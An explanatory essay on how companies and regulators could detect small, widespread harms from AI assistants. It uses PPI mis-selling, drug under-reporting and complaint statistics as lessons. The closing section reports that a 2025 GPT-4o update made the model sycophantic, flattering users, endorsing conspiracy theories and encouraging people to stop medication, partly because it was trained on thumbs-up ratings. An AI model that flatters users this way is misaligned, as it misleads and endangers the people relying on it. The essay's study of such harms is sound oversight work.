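# Detecting diffuse harms from deployed AI before they surface as complaints

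## What diffuse harm is and why it is hard to see

Diffuse harm is small or hard to notice for each person but large in total because it affects many people. AI assistants such as ChatGPT could cause a good deal of it. Suppose an assistant tells a user to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. The user posts a screenshot, newspapers print it, and the company apologises and changes the program within days. Now suppose the same assistant tends to direct people who ask about savings to a well-known account that pays half a percentage point less interest than similar accounts elsewhere. Someone who follows the advice with £4,000 is £20 worse off after a year. Millions of people could each lose that much and see nothing to report, because the answer looks fine to anyone who reads it.

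*The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), a UK Government Communications guide for organisations that give AI tools to their staff, contrasts deepfakes, which everyone can see and foresee, with an employee who privately writes a report with an AI tool and never checks it. The second problem can go unnoticed until it becomes a crisis.

### Four features

A harm is diffuse when the loss to each person is small, many people bear it, it takes time to appear, and nothing in a person's experience connects it to its cause. Each of these conditions removes one of the ways people usually discover harm.

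Few people would spend an afternoon on the phone complaining about a £20 loss, even if they knew exactly where the money had gone, and they have other reasons to stay silent. The harm matters because it affects so many people, but nobody's bank statement shows the total. Usually only the company that runs the assistant has enough of the conversations to add it up. Delay also makes the harm harder to see, because interest builds up over a year, and by then the user may have deleted the chat and the company may have replaced the model that wrote the answer.

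The missing link to the cause is probably the worst of the four. An overcharged customer has a bill with a wrong number on it, but the saver's statement doesn't show the interest another bank would have paid. The government toolkit gives a workplace example, a thought experiment about an employee named Marco. His employer automates all the easy tasks so that staff can concentrate on demanding ones. But the easy tasks had given staff a rest, and without them Marco and his team tire and get less done. Because a team can slow down for many reasons, the employer may never suspect the automation and may well automate more.

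"Small" here refers to how much of the loss a person can perceive, rather than the sum involved. Someone whom an assistant wrongly tells that they do not qualify for a state benefit may lose thousands of pounds without noticing, because the money never arrived. That harm belongs in the same category as the saver's £20.

UK Government Communications expects hidden risks to surface eventually, either through an obvious harm or through a thorough investigation. It gives the example of aviation, where investigators recover the flight recorder after a crash and work backwards to the cause. Diffuse harm may never produce an incident to investigate. If twenty pounds is lost on a million separate occasions, nobody opens an inquiry because no single event prompts one. Anyone looking for this kind of harm therefore has to start before there is an incident.

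Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, argue that some effects of AI systems are invisible in any single exchange and appear only across many exchanges and over time. They imagine a writing assistant used by several teams in one organisation. Every text suits its purpose, and only someone who looks across the teams would see that unrelated documents have taken on nearly the same structure. The paper contains no measurements, though this point hardly needs them. If an assistant recommends a savings account that is plainly worse than its rivals, an expert could spot the fault in one transcript. But if several accounts are equally good and the assistant names the same bank nine times in ten, every transcript is defensible, and the tilt shows up only when someone counts the recommendations across many conversations.

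### Detection lag and response lag

A harm's duration has two parts. Detection lag runs from the start of the harm until someone able to act has evidence of it. Response lag runs from then until someone stops the harm or puts it right.

Detection lag ends when the evidence reaches someone able to act, meaning a person or body with power over the product, such as the company, a regulator or a court. A user with a vague suspicion doesn't qualify, and neither does an outside researcher with some odd transcripts, because they cannot change the assistant. If an update in January introduces the poor savings advice, the company's safety team finds it in September, and the company corrects it the following March, the detection lag is eight months and the response lag is six.

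More monitoring could have shortened the eight months, but not the six. In those six months, managers may have argued over whether the finding was real, whose budget should cover the repair, and whether a correction would make the assistant worse at something else, with nobody required to decide. The remedy is to set a level of measured harm at which a named person has the authority and duty to act, and to agree on it before anyone knows whose product will reach it. The company still needs good measurement, because otherwise it can't tell when the rule applies.

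For about two decades before most buyers complained, British banks sold payment protection insurance (PPI), a policy meant to cover loan repayments, to people it did not suit. In cases like this, it helps to separate the time before anyone able to act knew about the problem from the time when someone knew, because the two periods require different reforms.

For an AI assistant, the response lag could in principle be very short, because the company can change every user's answers by changing one program, whereas a bank would have to retrain thousands of sales staff. Repaying the people harmed could take years after the bad answers stop, because the company has to find those who followed the advice, and their conversations may no longer exist. Anyone who quotes a response lag should say whether it ends when the bad answers stop or when the people harmed are repaid.

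### How small rates become large numbers

OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Its head of consumer product, Adam Fry, repeated that figure in November 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. CTV News reported a count of 900 million in late February. Google's assistant, Gemini, has also passed 1 billion users, but Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, specifies that these are monthly users. A monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month, so it isn't directly comparable with a weekly one. Adding the two counts would also double-count people who use both assistants.

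The faster a product grows, the more people a fault can reach before it is detected. Facebook needed more than twice as long as ChatGPT to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. A fault present in ChatGPT from late February to late September 2026 could have reached a third more weekly users at the end of that period than at the start.

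People have also changed what they ask. Fry said early use was mostly writing and coding, but that over the past year users had moved into questions about products, places, finance and health. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes Fry's explanation that ChatGPT runs a web search for finance and health questions to get current, factual information. That should help with out-of-date interest rates, but it would do less about a tendency to prefer one bank. The shift in topics also makes errors harder for users to catch. Users can run code or read through a letter, but they mostly ask about savings accounts or symptoms because they cannot judge the answer themselves.

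Most of these users pay nothing. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, calculates that roughly one weekly user in twelve has a paid plan. The others use a free service, which OpenAI supports with advertising (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*). Free users who get poor advice have no bill to query or refund to claim, so they have one less occasion to notice that the advice was poor.

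If one in twenty of the 1.2 billion weekly users asks about savings in a given week, that is 60 million people. If one in a hundred of those gets the poor recommendation from the savings example and follows it, that week's advice costs 600,000 people £20 each over the following year, or £12 million in total. Only the 1.2 billion is a real figure. The rates are guesses, and the true ones could be far lower, but at a tenth of the assumed overall rate, 60,000 people a week would still follow the poor recommendation.

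Multiplying the weekly loss by 52 gives the yearly loss only if every week brings new people, in which case about 31 million people lose £624 million. If the same 600,000 people come back every week to ask about the same £4,000, the loss is still only £12 million, because each of them can put that money in the wrong account only once. The count of bad conversations would be the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing which conversations belong to the same person, which conflicts with privacy. Skumanich and Kim rule out following individuals from one session to the next, and regard this limit as a condition of legitimate monitoring. Under that rule, monitors could not tell which total was right unless users agreed to take part in a closer study.

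### A few statistical ideas

Prevalence is the share of conversations or users with a defined harm or warning sign. A prevalence figure means little without its denominator. In the savings example, prevalence is one in a hundred among people who asked about savings that week and one in two thousand among all users. Both figures are correct, but a company could make the harm look rarer by reporting only the second.

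Nobody can read every conversation, so investigators read some and draw conclusions about the rest. This works if they sample at random, with each conversation equally likely to be selected. Conversations that users have complained about can't replace a random sample because they over-represent the harms people notice, and diffuse harms are hard to notice.

A random sample can still mislead if it is small. Suppose, generously, that a reviewer could recognise every affected saver from the transcripts. If the reviewer looked at a week of conversations from 100 random users, the chance of meeting no affected saver would be about 95 in 100, so finding none would be almost no evidence that the harm was absent. With 10,000 users the reviewer should expect five cases, but luck could make it one or ten. Scaled up to all users, one case would suggest 120,000 affected people and ten would suggest 1.2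 million, when the truth is 600,000. The margin of error is how far a sample's answer may plausibly fall from the true figure because of who happened to be in the sample. It shrinks as the sample grows, and a sample of a million users would usually bring the estimate to within about 55,000 of the truth. A larger sample will not fix a badly chosen definition of harm, however, and the margin of error does not cover that mistake.

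People can't read a million users' conversations, so a program called a classifier has to do most of the labelling. It can flag a harmless conversation (a false alarm) or fail to flag a harmful one (a missed case). When the harm is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If five of 10,000 users are affected and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the unaffected users, it will raise about 100 false alarms, or about twenty for every real case. Publishing the raw number of flags would then overstate the harm about twentyfold. Missed cases make the count too low, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

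Even a perfect reading of the transcripts would show only what the assistant wrote, not whether people ended up poorer. Finding that out requires a comparison group of people who are alike in every way that matters except that they did not get the advice. Comparing users who asked about savings with users who did not would be misleading, because people who ask where to keep their savings probably pay more attention to money. They might finish the year with better returns in spite of the poor advice, which would make the assistant look helpful. The best protection is to assign versions of the assistant at random, so that, apart from chance differences, the two groups differ only in the version they get.

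### The order of work

The search for diffuse harm from AI assistants has six steps. Investigators choose which harms to look for and write down what would count as a case. They estimate prevalence from a random sample of conversations. They run scripted-user tests, in which a person or program poses as an ordinary user and testers score the replies, much as mystery shoppers do with sales staff. They compare users' outcomes over time with those of a comparison group. When they find a fault, they conduct a look-back review, systematically checking past conversations whether or not anyone complained. When the measured harm reaches an action threshold, a level that the company or its regulator set in advance, a named person must investigate, change the assistant or withdraw it.

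## How PPI mis-selling lasted two decades

Payment protection insurance covers a borrower's repayments if the borrower falls ill, has an accident or loses a job. British banks sold it alongside loans, credit cards and mortgages, and so did furniture shops and mail-order catalogues. It suited some buyers well. *The impact of PPI mis-selling on the Financial Ombudsman Service* (Thomas, 2016) cites the regulator's estimate that firms sold 45 million policies between 1990 and 2010 and took £44 billion in premiums, or nearly £1,000 a policy. Other estimates run as high as 60 million policies.

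### What buyers paid for

Exclusions could make a policy worthless to its buyer. Unemployment cover was often useless to self-employed people, who have no employer to make them redundant, and policies commonly excluded illnesses the buyer already had. In 2008 the consumer group Which? estimated that up to two million borrowers might hold PPI they could never claim on, according to Pinsent Masons' *Regulator attacks payment protection insurance sales*.

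*Plevin v Paragon Personal Finance Limited* (2014), a UK Supreme Court judgment, describes one sale in detail. In 2006 Susan Plevin, a 59-year-old college lecturer, answered a broker's leaflet and borrowed £34,000 over ten years. The broker also proposed PPI, which cost £5,780 and lasted only five years. The lender added that price to the loan, so Plevin owed £39,780 from the first day. The broker kept £1,870 of the £5,780, the lender kept £2,280, and the insurer, which carried the risk, received £1,630. A guide given to Plevin mentioned that the lender paid commission, but nobody told her how much. Policies like hers, where the buyer pays the whole price at the start, are called single-premium policies, and they caused much of the trouble that followed.

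Plevin's 72% commission was not unusual. The Competition Commission, a public body that investigated markets where competition seemed weak, spent more than three years on PPI. *Developments in PPI markets since the 2009 report*, an appendix to its final report, gives typical commissions of 50 to 80% of the premium on loan and credit card policies, and 40 to 65% on mortgage policies. The largest sellers earned about £2.6 billion a year from PPI between 2003 and 2005.

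Some of that money reached the sales staff. Which? told a parliamentary inquiry that some employees earned six times more commission on a loan if they sold PPI with it. The Competition Commission's *PPI Provisional Findings* (2008) reported evidence suggesting that expensive PPI was also subsidising the interest rates that some lenders advertised on personal loans. If only one bank had given up PPI, it would therefore probably have had to raise its loan rate while its rivals kept theirs low.

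Most customers had come for a loan, concentrated on the interest rate, and made a snap decision when the insurance came up. Sales staff told some of them it was compulsory. Others assumed it would help their application. Which? found that over a million people believed credit card PPI was a condition of getting the card or would improve their chances. Many buyers did not know they had bought insurance, which was easy to miss when the lender added the price to the loan and sent no separate bill. Years later, the ombudsman needed a team of more than 100 people just for cases in which the firm and the customer disagreed about whether a policy existed. Thomas reports that, at times, up to a fifth of those customers did have one.

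The Competition Commission found that PPI insurers paid out only 14% of premiums in claims, against 54% for home insurance, according to The Independent. Insurers accepted 1.25 claims for every 100 active policies in 2006, and still only 2.27 in 2009, when unemployment was rising in a recession.

The low claims rate helps to explain why mis-selling stayed hidden. Buyers usually learned about an exclusion when the insurer refused their claim, and in any one year hardly anyone claimed, so most kept paying for cover they had never tested. Low pay-outs don't prove mis-selling, though, since an honest seller can also overcharge.

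### Warnings before 2005

Complaints came from the people who did find out. In 1997 the Insurance Ombudsman Bureau, which settled disputes between insurers and their customers, drew attention to insurers that rejected PPI claims because of exclusions nobody had made clear. It had received 446 complaints about PPI. Which? published an article on the same problem in September 1998. In April 2001 the Financial Ombudsman Service, which had taken over the bureau's work, warned that sellers did not always take enough care to check that a policy suited the buyer.

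If 1997 sales were average for the two decades, 446 complaints meant about one for every 5,000 policies sold that year. A bank executive could honestly have concluded from that rate that PPI was going well. These early warnings did not show how common the fault was, and nobody tried to find out.

PPI mis-selling lasted so long partly because the main financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), took over the regulation of insurance sales only in January 2005. By then, the largest sellers had sold 15.4 million policies in 2003 and 2004 alone.

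In September 2005 the charity Citizens Advice published *The Protection Racket*. The report was built from cases that the charity's local offices had sent in between January 2004 and April 2005, according to *Criticism of the payment protection insurance market*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. Citizens Advice attached a super-complaint, a formal request that certain consumer groups can make for the competition authorities to examine a whole market. The Office of Fair Trading studied PPI and referred it to the Competition Commission in February 2007. The Commission published its conclusions in January 2009, more than three years after the super-complaint. The FSA collected evidence more quickly.

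### What the FSA found when it looked

The FSA began its first review within months of taking over and published the results in November 2005. Compliance Monitor's *The FSA's PPI Review* reports that FSA staff made 45 supervision visits to firms and that a market research company carried out 52 mystery shops at 19 firms.

Regular-premium policies sold with ordinary mortgages mostly met the rules, but the rest of the market did not. CMS's *FSA update on payment protection insurance* summarises the findings on 30 firms that sold PPI with cards, catalogues, loans and sub-prime mortgages. Around half had not taken reasonable steps to check that a buyer would be eligible to claim, and around half trained their staff inadequately. Most of the advice was poor, and most firms that sold by telephone said too little about exclusions. The FSA identified single-premium policies as a particular weakness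 and wrote to chief executives asking for urgent action.

With a sample of only thirty firms, "around half" would put the true share that failed to check whether customers could ever claim anywhere from about a third to two thirds, if the FSA had drawn the firms at random. The true share could be lower if the FSA chose firms it was already worried about. Neither point makes much practical difference, because even a third would be a scandal. A common fault also takes far fewer checks to find than a rare one like the poor savings advice. Even if only one PPI sale in twenty had gone wrong, 52 independent mystery shops would have had a 93% chance of finding at least one bad sale.

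The FSA then looked at PPI again several times, visiting 40 firms in its second review. MPA's *OFT highlights PPI concerns*, from the mortgage trade press, reports that many firms had raised their standards but that customers still weren't being told clearly that PPI was optional or what it would cost.

For its third review, in 2007, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) examined 150 firms and sent mystery shoppers to lenders that offered personal loans. *FSA publishes latest findings on PPI* (2007) lists five things the regulator had wanted firms to improve. They had improved two: nearly all now told customers that PPI was optional, and nearly all single-premium policies now carried a refund on cancellation. Firms had made little or no progress on the other three. Many still did not explain the product and its price, tell customers whether they were eligible, or say why a recommended policy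 met their needs. Eleven firms stopped selling PPI, some only until they had retrained staff, and four large firms began to review their past sales.

By autumn 2008 the mystery shoppers were visiting bank branches and asking for personal loans. The FSA called the results "worse than expected". According to Out-Law's *Payment protection insurance sales practices 'worse than expected', says FSA*, staff told very few of these customers that the premium would be added to the loan or that they would pay interest on it, and warned only half about the main exclusions. The FSA had already been worried about this kind of policy in 2005.

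Enforcement ran alongside the reviews, but the fines were small. By September 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) had fined five firms a total of just under £1.6 million for poor PPI selling. The largest sellers' income from PPI that year was £2.2 billion, so they earned the equivalent of all five fines about every six hours. The FSA's policy statement of August 2010 counts 24 enforcement actions and £12.6 million in fines, or about two days' income at the 2007 rate. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, concluded in *Financial services mis-selling* (2016) that many firms appear to have judged the immediate gains from mis-selling greater than the possible cost of later fines and compensation. These figures suggest that the firms were right about the fines, but they badly underestimated the compensation.

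### The end of sales and the fight over past ones

On 24 February 2009 the FSA asked firms to stop selling single-premium PPI with unsecured personal loans by 29 May. Several large banks had already stopped, but the Competition Commission's *Payment protection insurance market investigation* (2010) points out that nothing in law prevented them from starting again.

The Competition Commission's *PPI — Final Report* (2009), a press release of that January, announced firmer measures: a ban on single-premium policies and a seven-day gap between selling someone credit and selling them PPI, to give the customer time to compare prices. Barclays appealed, and in October 2009 the Competition Appeal Tribunal upheld part of its challenge, though Thomas describes the challenge as unsuccessful. The Tribunal left the finding of weak competition in place but quashed the gap because the Commission had not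 weighed the inconvenience to customers. The Commission reconsidered and a year later decided on the gap again, except for PPI sold with catalogue credit. By then Lloyds, the largest seller, had stopped offering PPI.

In August 2010 the FSA set out how firms should judge complaints about policies already sold, with an open letter that listed common sales failings. The FSA also explained when a firm should look for flaws that might have affected customers who had never complained. The British Bankers' Association took the FSA and the ombudsman to the High Court, arguing that they were applying new standards to old sales. It lost in April 2011 and dropped the case in May.

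The banks' argument was stronger than its reputation suggests. CMS had raised a version of it in 2005, when it noted that the FSA's detailed rules did not require an eligibility check if the firm gave no advice, and asked whether the regulator was using its general principles to add requirements by the "back-door". The banks had an even stronger case on commissions. The FSA had consulted on them in 2002 and 2003 and chosen not to make sellers disclose their commission to ordinary customers, partly because it thought people shopped around for insurance. The Court of Appeal later considered a loan on which the lender had taken an undisclosed 87% of the premium. It called the figure "quite startling" but found nothing unfair, since the lender had followed the rules. The UK Supreme Court said in Plevin's case in 2014 that this decision was wrong, which meant that a lender that had followed the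 FSA's commission rules in 2006 could still have treated its customer unfairly.

The argument that standards were applied retrospectively is much weaker for the rest of what went wrong. Nobody needed a rulebook to know that they should not call optional insurance compulsory. A bank might still make the argument about its sales in the 1990s, but its chief executive had the standard in writing from the FSA in November 2005. The largest sellers sold about 12 million more policies from the start of 2006 to November 2009.

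### When the complaints came

Most complaints arrived after most sales had ended. The table shows the Competition Commission's sales figures for the largest sellers next to complaints to firms and new ombudsman cases. The complaint and ombudsman figures come from Thomas, except the 2014 complaints figure, which comes from the National Audit Office. A dash means these sources give no annual figure.

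| Year | Policies sold by largest sellers | Complaints to firms | New ombudsman cases (year from April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 8.3 million | – | – |
| 2004 | 7.1 million | – | – |
| 2005 | 4.9 million | – | – |
| 2006 | 4.1 million | – | 1,832 |
| 2007 | 3.8 million | – | 10,675 |
| 2008 | 2.7 million | – | 31,066 |
| 2009 | 1.4 million (11 months) | under 300,000 | 49,196 |
| 2010 | – | 700,000 | 104,597 |
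| 2011 | – | 1.5 million | 157,716 |
| 2012 | – | over 4 million | 378,699 |
| 2013 | – | – | 399,939 |
| 2014 | – | 2.3 million | 204,943 |

The ombudsman received fewer than 2,000 PPI cases in the twelve months from April 2006, even after a super-complaint and about two critical FSA reports. Anyone judging the size of the problem by complaints would have placed its peak about ten years too late.

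The court case set off much of the surge. Complaints to firms rose from about 50,000 a month in early 2011 to about 150,000 right after the banks gave up the case, and to over 600,000 by May 2012. Newspapers had covered the case, and consumer campaigners were urging people to claim, but Thomas considers claims management companies by far the biggest cause. These companies pursue compensation for customers and typically keep about a quarter of it. The number authorised to handle financial claims rose from fewer than 400 in 2008 to more than 1,200 in 2010. They submitted about 80% of the PPI complaints the ombudsman received.

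Claims management companies had a poor reputation, and many of the claims they filed were careless. One ombudsman employee told Thomas that most of them took a "box-ticking approach" and added little. They did, however, alert people who might have a claim, including customers who had never noticed the policy and so could not have complained on their own. The National Audit Office estimates that the companies took between £3.8 billion and £5 billion of the £22.2 billion that firms paid out between April 2011 and November 2015. The companies' own regulator recorded much less, £2.17 billion of revenue from all financial claims in the six years to 2014–15. The higher estimate seems more plausible. If the companies handled 80% of the £22.2 billion and charged a quarter of it in fees, they would have taken £4.4 billion, although the 80% comes from cases that reached the ombudsman and may not hold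 for the others.

By the time of Thomas's review, firms had sold at least 45 million policies and received over 16.5 million claims, and the ombudsman had received 1.3 million cases. Subtracting claims from policies doesn't give the number of victims who never came forward, because some policies were sound and some claimants had no policy. The five largest banking groups had paid or set aside £26.7 billion, and the ombudsman still expected another 300,000 cases over the next three years.

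In 2008 the ombudsman asked the FSA to find a way of dealing with PPI that did not depend on people complaining, but nothing came of it. Thomas doubts that a scheme run by the regulator would have compensated people any better, because the cases varied so much. That may be right about buyers who complained, but it overlooks those who never did, who were the reason for wanting another method.

### How much of the delay was ignorance

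The typical buyer did not know that PPI was being mis-sold, but whether other people knew depends on the year.

The latest defensible date for detection is November 2005, when the FSA had both the power to intervene and its own measurements. If the harm began in 1990, where the regulator's count of policies starts, detection took almost sixteen years. Firms had already sold around two thirds of the policies by then, so most of the mis-selling probably happened before the regulator had measured anything.

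Detection could arguably be dated earlier because of what the sellers knew and could do. Banks knew what commission they paid their staff and could change their own sales methods whenever they liked. They had complaints from customers whose claims had failed. Lenders also normally ask loan applicants what they do for a living, so a lender could have compared its list of self-employed borrowers with its list of PPI customers. If the ombudsman's 2001 warning should have been enough to make them check, detection took eleven years, and the largest sellers alone sold more than 32 million policies afterwards.

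The 2001 warning was thin evidence, though, and it is probably fairer to say that the industry had reason to investigate than that it knew about the mis-selling. The delay is hard to excuse because investigating took so little effort. Once a body with the power to act became interested, it needed less than a year, 45 visits and 52 conversations with sales staff. Any large bank could have paid for the same exercise in 1998.

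Ignorance explains very little of the delay after November 2005, when the FSA published its first report. Later reviews covered more firms and described the failures in more detail, but the central finding hardly changed. The date by which the regulator wanted single-premium loan policies off the market came three and a half years after the first report. From 2006 to 2008, the largest sellers sold 4.9 million PPI policies with personal loans, many of them single-premium. This delay was response lag, as was the wait for compensation. From October 2010 to May 2011, the banks' court challenge prevented the ombudsman from working on most PPI cases, and the banks put large numbers of complaints on hold. In November 2015, ten years after the first review, 39,300 people had been waiting more than two years for the ombudsman to settle their case.

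## What complaints and incident reports show and miss

A complaint is counted only if the harmed person completes several steps, and most people don't complete them all. Complaints can also come late, as with payment protection insurance (PPI), where they peaked years after sales did.

The saver whom an assistant directed to an account paying half a percentage point too little has several steps to take before complaining. They have to notice that the interest is low, connect it with a chat from months ago, find out where to complain, and decide that £20 is worth the trouble. Then whoever receives the complaint has to file it where someone looking for poor savings advice would find it. If it goes under "inaccurate answers", along with complaints about wrong football scores, it will probably never be counted as a financial harm.

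The table shows how many of a million harmed people would complete each of these steps. The percentages are invented for illustration, and each applies only to the people who completed the previous step.

| Step | Chance of completing it | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Suffers the harm | – | 1,000,000 |
| Notices a loss | 20% | 200,000 |
| Links it to the product | 30% | 60,000 |
| Knows where to complain and does so | 10% | 6,000 |
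| Has the complaint filed correctly | 30% | 1,800 |

The company gets about one usable report for every 560 people harmed. An easier complaints form would help only with the third step. Even if all 60,000 people who reached that step complained, the company would get 18,000 usable reports, and the other 940,000 people would still not know they had anything to complain about.

Complaint counts are also a poor way to rank harms. Suppose a billing fault charges 10,000 subscribers twice. If 90% notice, 90% of those know whom to blame, half of those complain, and the company files 60% of the complaints correctly, it gets 2,430 usable reports. A company that dealt with its most common complaints first would fix the double billing before the savings advice, even though the advice harmed a hundred times as many people.

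### How much goes unreported

*Consumer Detriment Survey 2024* (Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues, 2025) asked 6,371 UK adults about problems with things they had bought or used over twelve months. An estimated 72% had experienced at least one problem that caused them stress or lost them money or time. They took some action in 78% of incidents, which is much higher than the 10% in the table, but "action" included asking a relative for help or leaving an online review. When people acted, they contacted the seller in 75% of incidents, a dispute service or ombudsman in 5%, and a consumer rights organisation in 4%.

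Multiplying these figures by the 78% shows that sellers hear about nearly 60% of the problems their customers notice, while dispute services hear about roughly 4%. A regulator that relies on an ombudsman's caseload therefore sees only that 4%, and the seller, who has far better information, has less reason to publish it.

The survey covers only what Addario and colleagues call "revealed" detriment, meaning problems that consumers can see. All its percentages therefore start after the first step in the table, where most potential complainants about a diffuse harm probably drop out. Its instructions also excluded anything respondents had received free, so bad advice from a free AI assistant would not have counted, even if the user had noticed it.

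When people did nothing, the most common reason was that the problem was not serious enough (27% of those incidents), followed by a belief that complaining would not work (21%). The median product cost £30 in the "not serious enough" group and £100 where people took action. Only 6% said they were unclear how to complain, but most of these people had bought something from an identifiable seller. Knowing which official body to approach is harder. The National Audit Office reports that 80% of people surveyed in 2014–15 had some awareness of the Financial Ombudsman Service, but only 24% could name it without prompting.

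People also seem to differ in how readily they notice problems. In the consumer survey, 78% of people with degrees reported at least one problem, compared with 59% of people with no formal qualifications. Graduates may buy more or expect more, or people with less education may be harmed just as often but recognise it less. The survey data cannot distinguish these explanations. A company that relies on complaints to identify who its product is harming could easily overlook the people harmed most.

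Drug safety researchers have measured under-reporting more directly. They search intensively for adverse drug reactions (harmful effects of medicines) in a group of patients, then check how many of those reactions staff reported to the official scheme. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported. The median was slightly lower, at 85%, in studies that looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug.

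Under-reporting varies too much between studies for the 94% figure to justify multiplying every count of reports by about 17. In the middle half of the studies, under-reporting ranged from 82% to 98%, which gives multipliers from about 6 to 50. A hundred reports might therefore represent anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 patients, and a quarter of the studies fall below that range and another quarter above it.

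Health professionals underreport adverse drug reactions even though they have medical training and a patient in front of them, and most users of AI assistants are worse placed to report harm. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies of why these professionals don't report. Ignorance, including the belief that only serious reactions need reporting, came up in 56 of the studies. Lethargy, which covers lack of time and forgetting, came up in 55. In 22 studies, respondents doubted that anyone could tell whether the drug was responsible, and in 22 they did not have a form to hand. Little had changed since the group's previous review in 2009. Training raised reporting rates, but the effect faded.

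### Reports that come late

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that regulators or manufacturers took off the market between 1953 and 2013. The median time from launch to the first published report of a reaction was eight years, and the median time from that report to the first withdrawal in any country was six years. For drugs launched after 1960, these medians were four and three years, so much of the six-year delay reflects older drugs from a time of weaker regulation.

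The six years included time spent collecting better evidence as well as response lag, because one doctor's account of one patient may not have reached a regulator or may not have been enough to justify acting. Still, Onakpoya and colleagues found that when the first report came sooner after launch, withdrawal did not follow the report any faster. The study also leaves out every harmful drug that was never withdrawn, including any whose harm nobody has yet connected to the drug.

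Complaints can also mislead about whether a harm is growing or shrinking. Mis-selling made up 25% of customer complaints to UK financial firms in 2010 and 59% in 2014, but the rise came largely from old PPI sales. The Financial Conduct Authority, which replaced the FSA in 2013, collected data on complaints to firms, but the National Audit Office pointed out that the data did not show when the alleged mis-selling had happened. The regulator therefore could not use the data to tell whether its work was reducing mis-selling.

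Recording the date of the sale would have fixed much of this. The equivalent for an AI assistant is recording the date of the conversation and the version of the model that replied. Users rarely know the version, but a company can attach it automatically when someone reports a problem from inside the chat. Without the version, the company can't tell whether a complaint received in December concerns the current model or one it retired in March.

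### Getting something from weak reports

Regulators have often acted on poor evidence. In 71% of the drug withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, the best evidence available beforehand was case reports, which describe what happened to individual patients. That share has fallen to 35% for drugs launched from 2000 onwards, although there were only 26 of those. Some withdrawals may have been mistaken, but waiting for a large trial leaves patients taking a drug that may be harming them.

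Analysts can learn more from a large collection of weak reports than from any one of them, because they can compare the reports with each other. Drug safety specialists often use the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the corresponding share for all other drugs. The same arithmetic works for AI assistants. Suppose a consumer organisation collects complaints about several assistants, including one called Assistant A. Again, the numbers are invented.

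| | Reports of poor savings advice | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| Other assistants | 80 | 15,920 | 16,000 |

Savings advice makes up 40 of 2,000 reports about Assistant A, or 2%. It makes up 80 of 16,000 reports about the others, or 0.5%. The proportional reporting ratio is 2% divided by 0.5%, which is 4. In general, if *a* and *b* are the two counts in the first row, and *c* and *d* the two in the second:

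PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

The method works even when most cases go unreported. If only one in a hundred people who get poor savings advice reports it, whichever assistant they used, the 40 and the 80 shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays almost the same. Complaints about the other assistants also give a rough idea of how many savings complaints to expect. Without that comparison, 40 reports out of 2,000 would look minor.

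A ratio of 4 does not mean that Assistant A is four times as likely to give poor savings advice. The table contains no count of users, so the 40 reports could come from 50 affected people or 50,000. The ratio also depends on complaints unrelated to savings. If the company fixed a bug behind half of Assistant A's 1,960 other complaints, the ratio would nearly double to 7.8, even though the savings advice had not changed.

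Publicity has a similar effect. If a newspaper ran a story about Assistant A's savings advice, 60 more of the assistant's users might check their accounts and complain, raising the ratio to 9.7. Those complaints could all be justified, but the increase would reflect who had read the story more than any change in the assistant. The surge in PPI complaints similarly followed a court case and the growth of claims companies.

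The ratio is least able to detect diffuse harm when every product has the same fault. If all assistants favoured well-known banks, savings complaints would make up a similar share of reports about each one, and the ratio would be about 1. Comparing banks by their share of PPI complaints would have had the same problem, because poor selling was common across the industry. A low ratio therefore offers little reassurance, though a high one is still a good reason to investigate.

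Collecting reports achieves little unless someone analyses them together. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank and requires a reply. Academics have found worrying patterns in its database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from looking at the complaints as a whole. The national vaccine reporting system, VAERS, exists to find such patterns. Its analysts look for reactions that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and finding one can prompt further research.

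Early in the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues think VAERS could have confirmed this sooner if analysts had broken the reports down by demographic group from the start. Poor advice from an AI assistant could also be concentrated in one group of users, and a ratio calculated across all users would then dilute the signal.

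### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI companies receive several kinds of feedback that drug regulators don't. ChatGPT users can give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some write to customer support or post about their experiences online. Thumbs ratings are plentiful, but they record how someone felt about a reply just after reading it, and the saver who got poor advice would probably have clicked thumbs-up. Support tickets come from people who already know something is wrong, so they are more useful for finding double billing than poor savings advice.

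An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Dai and colleagues describe complaints that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication.

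User ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. In one stage of training, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

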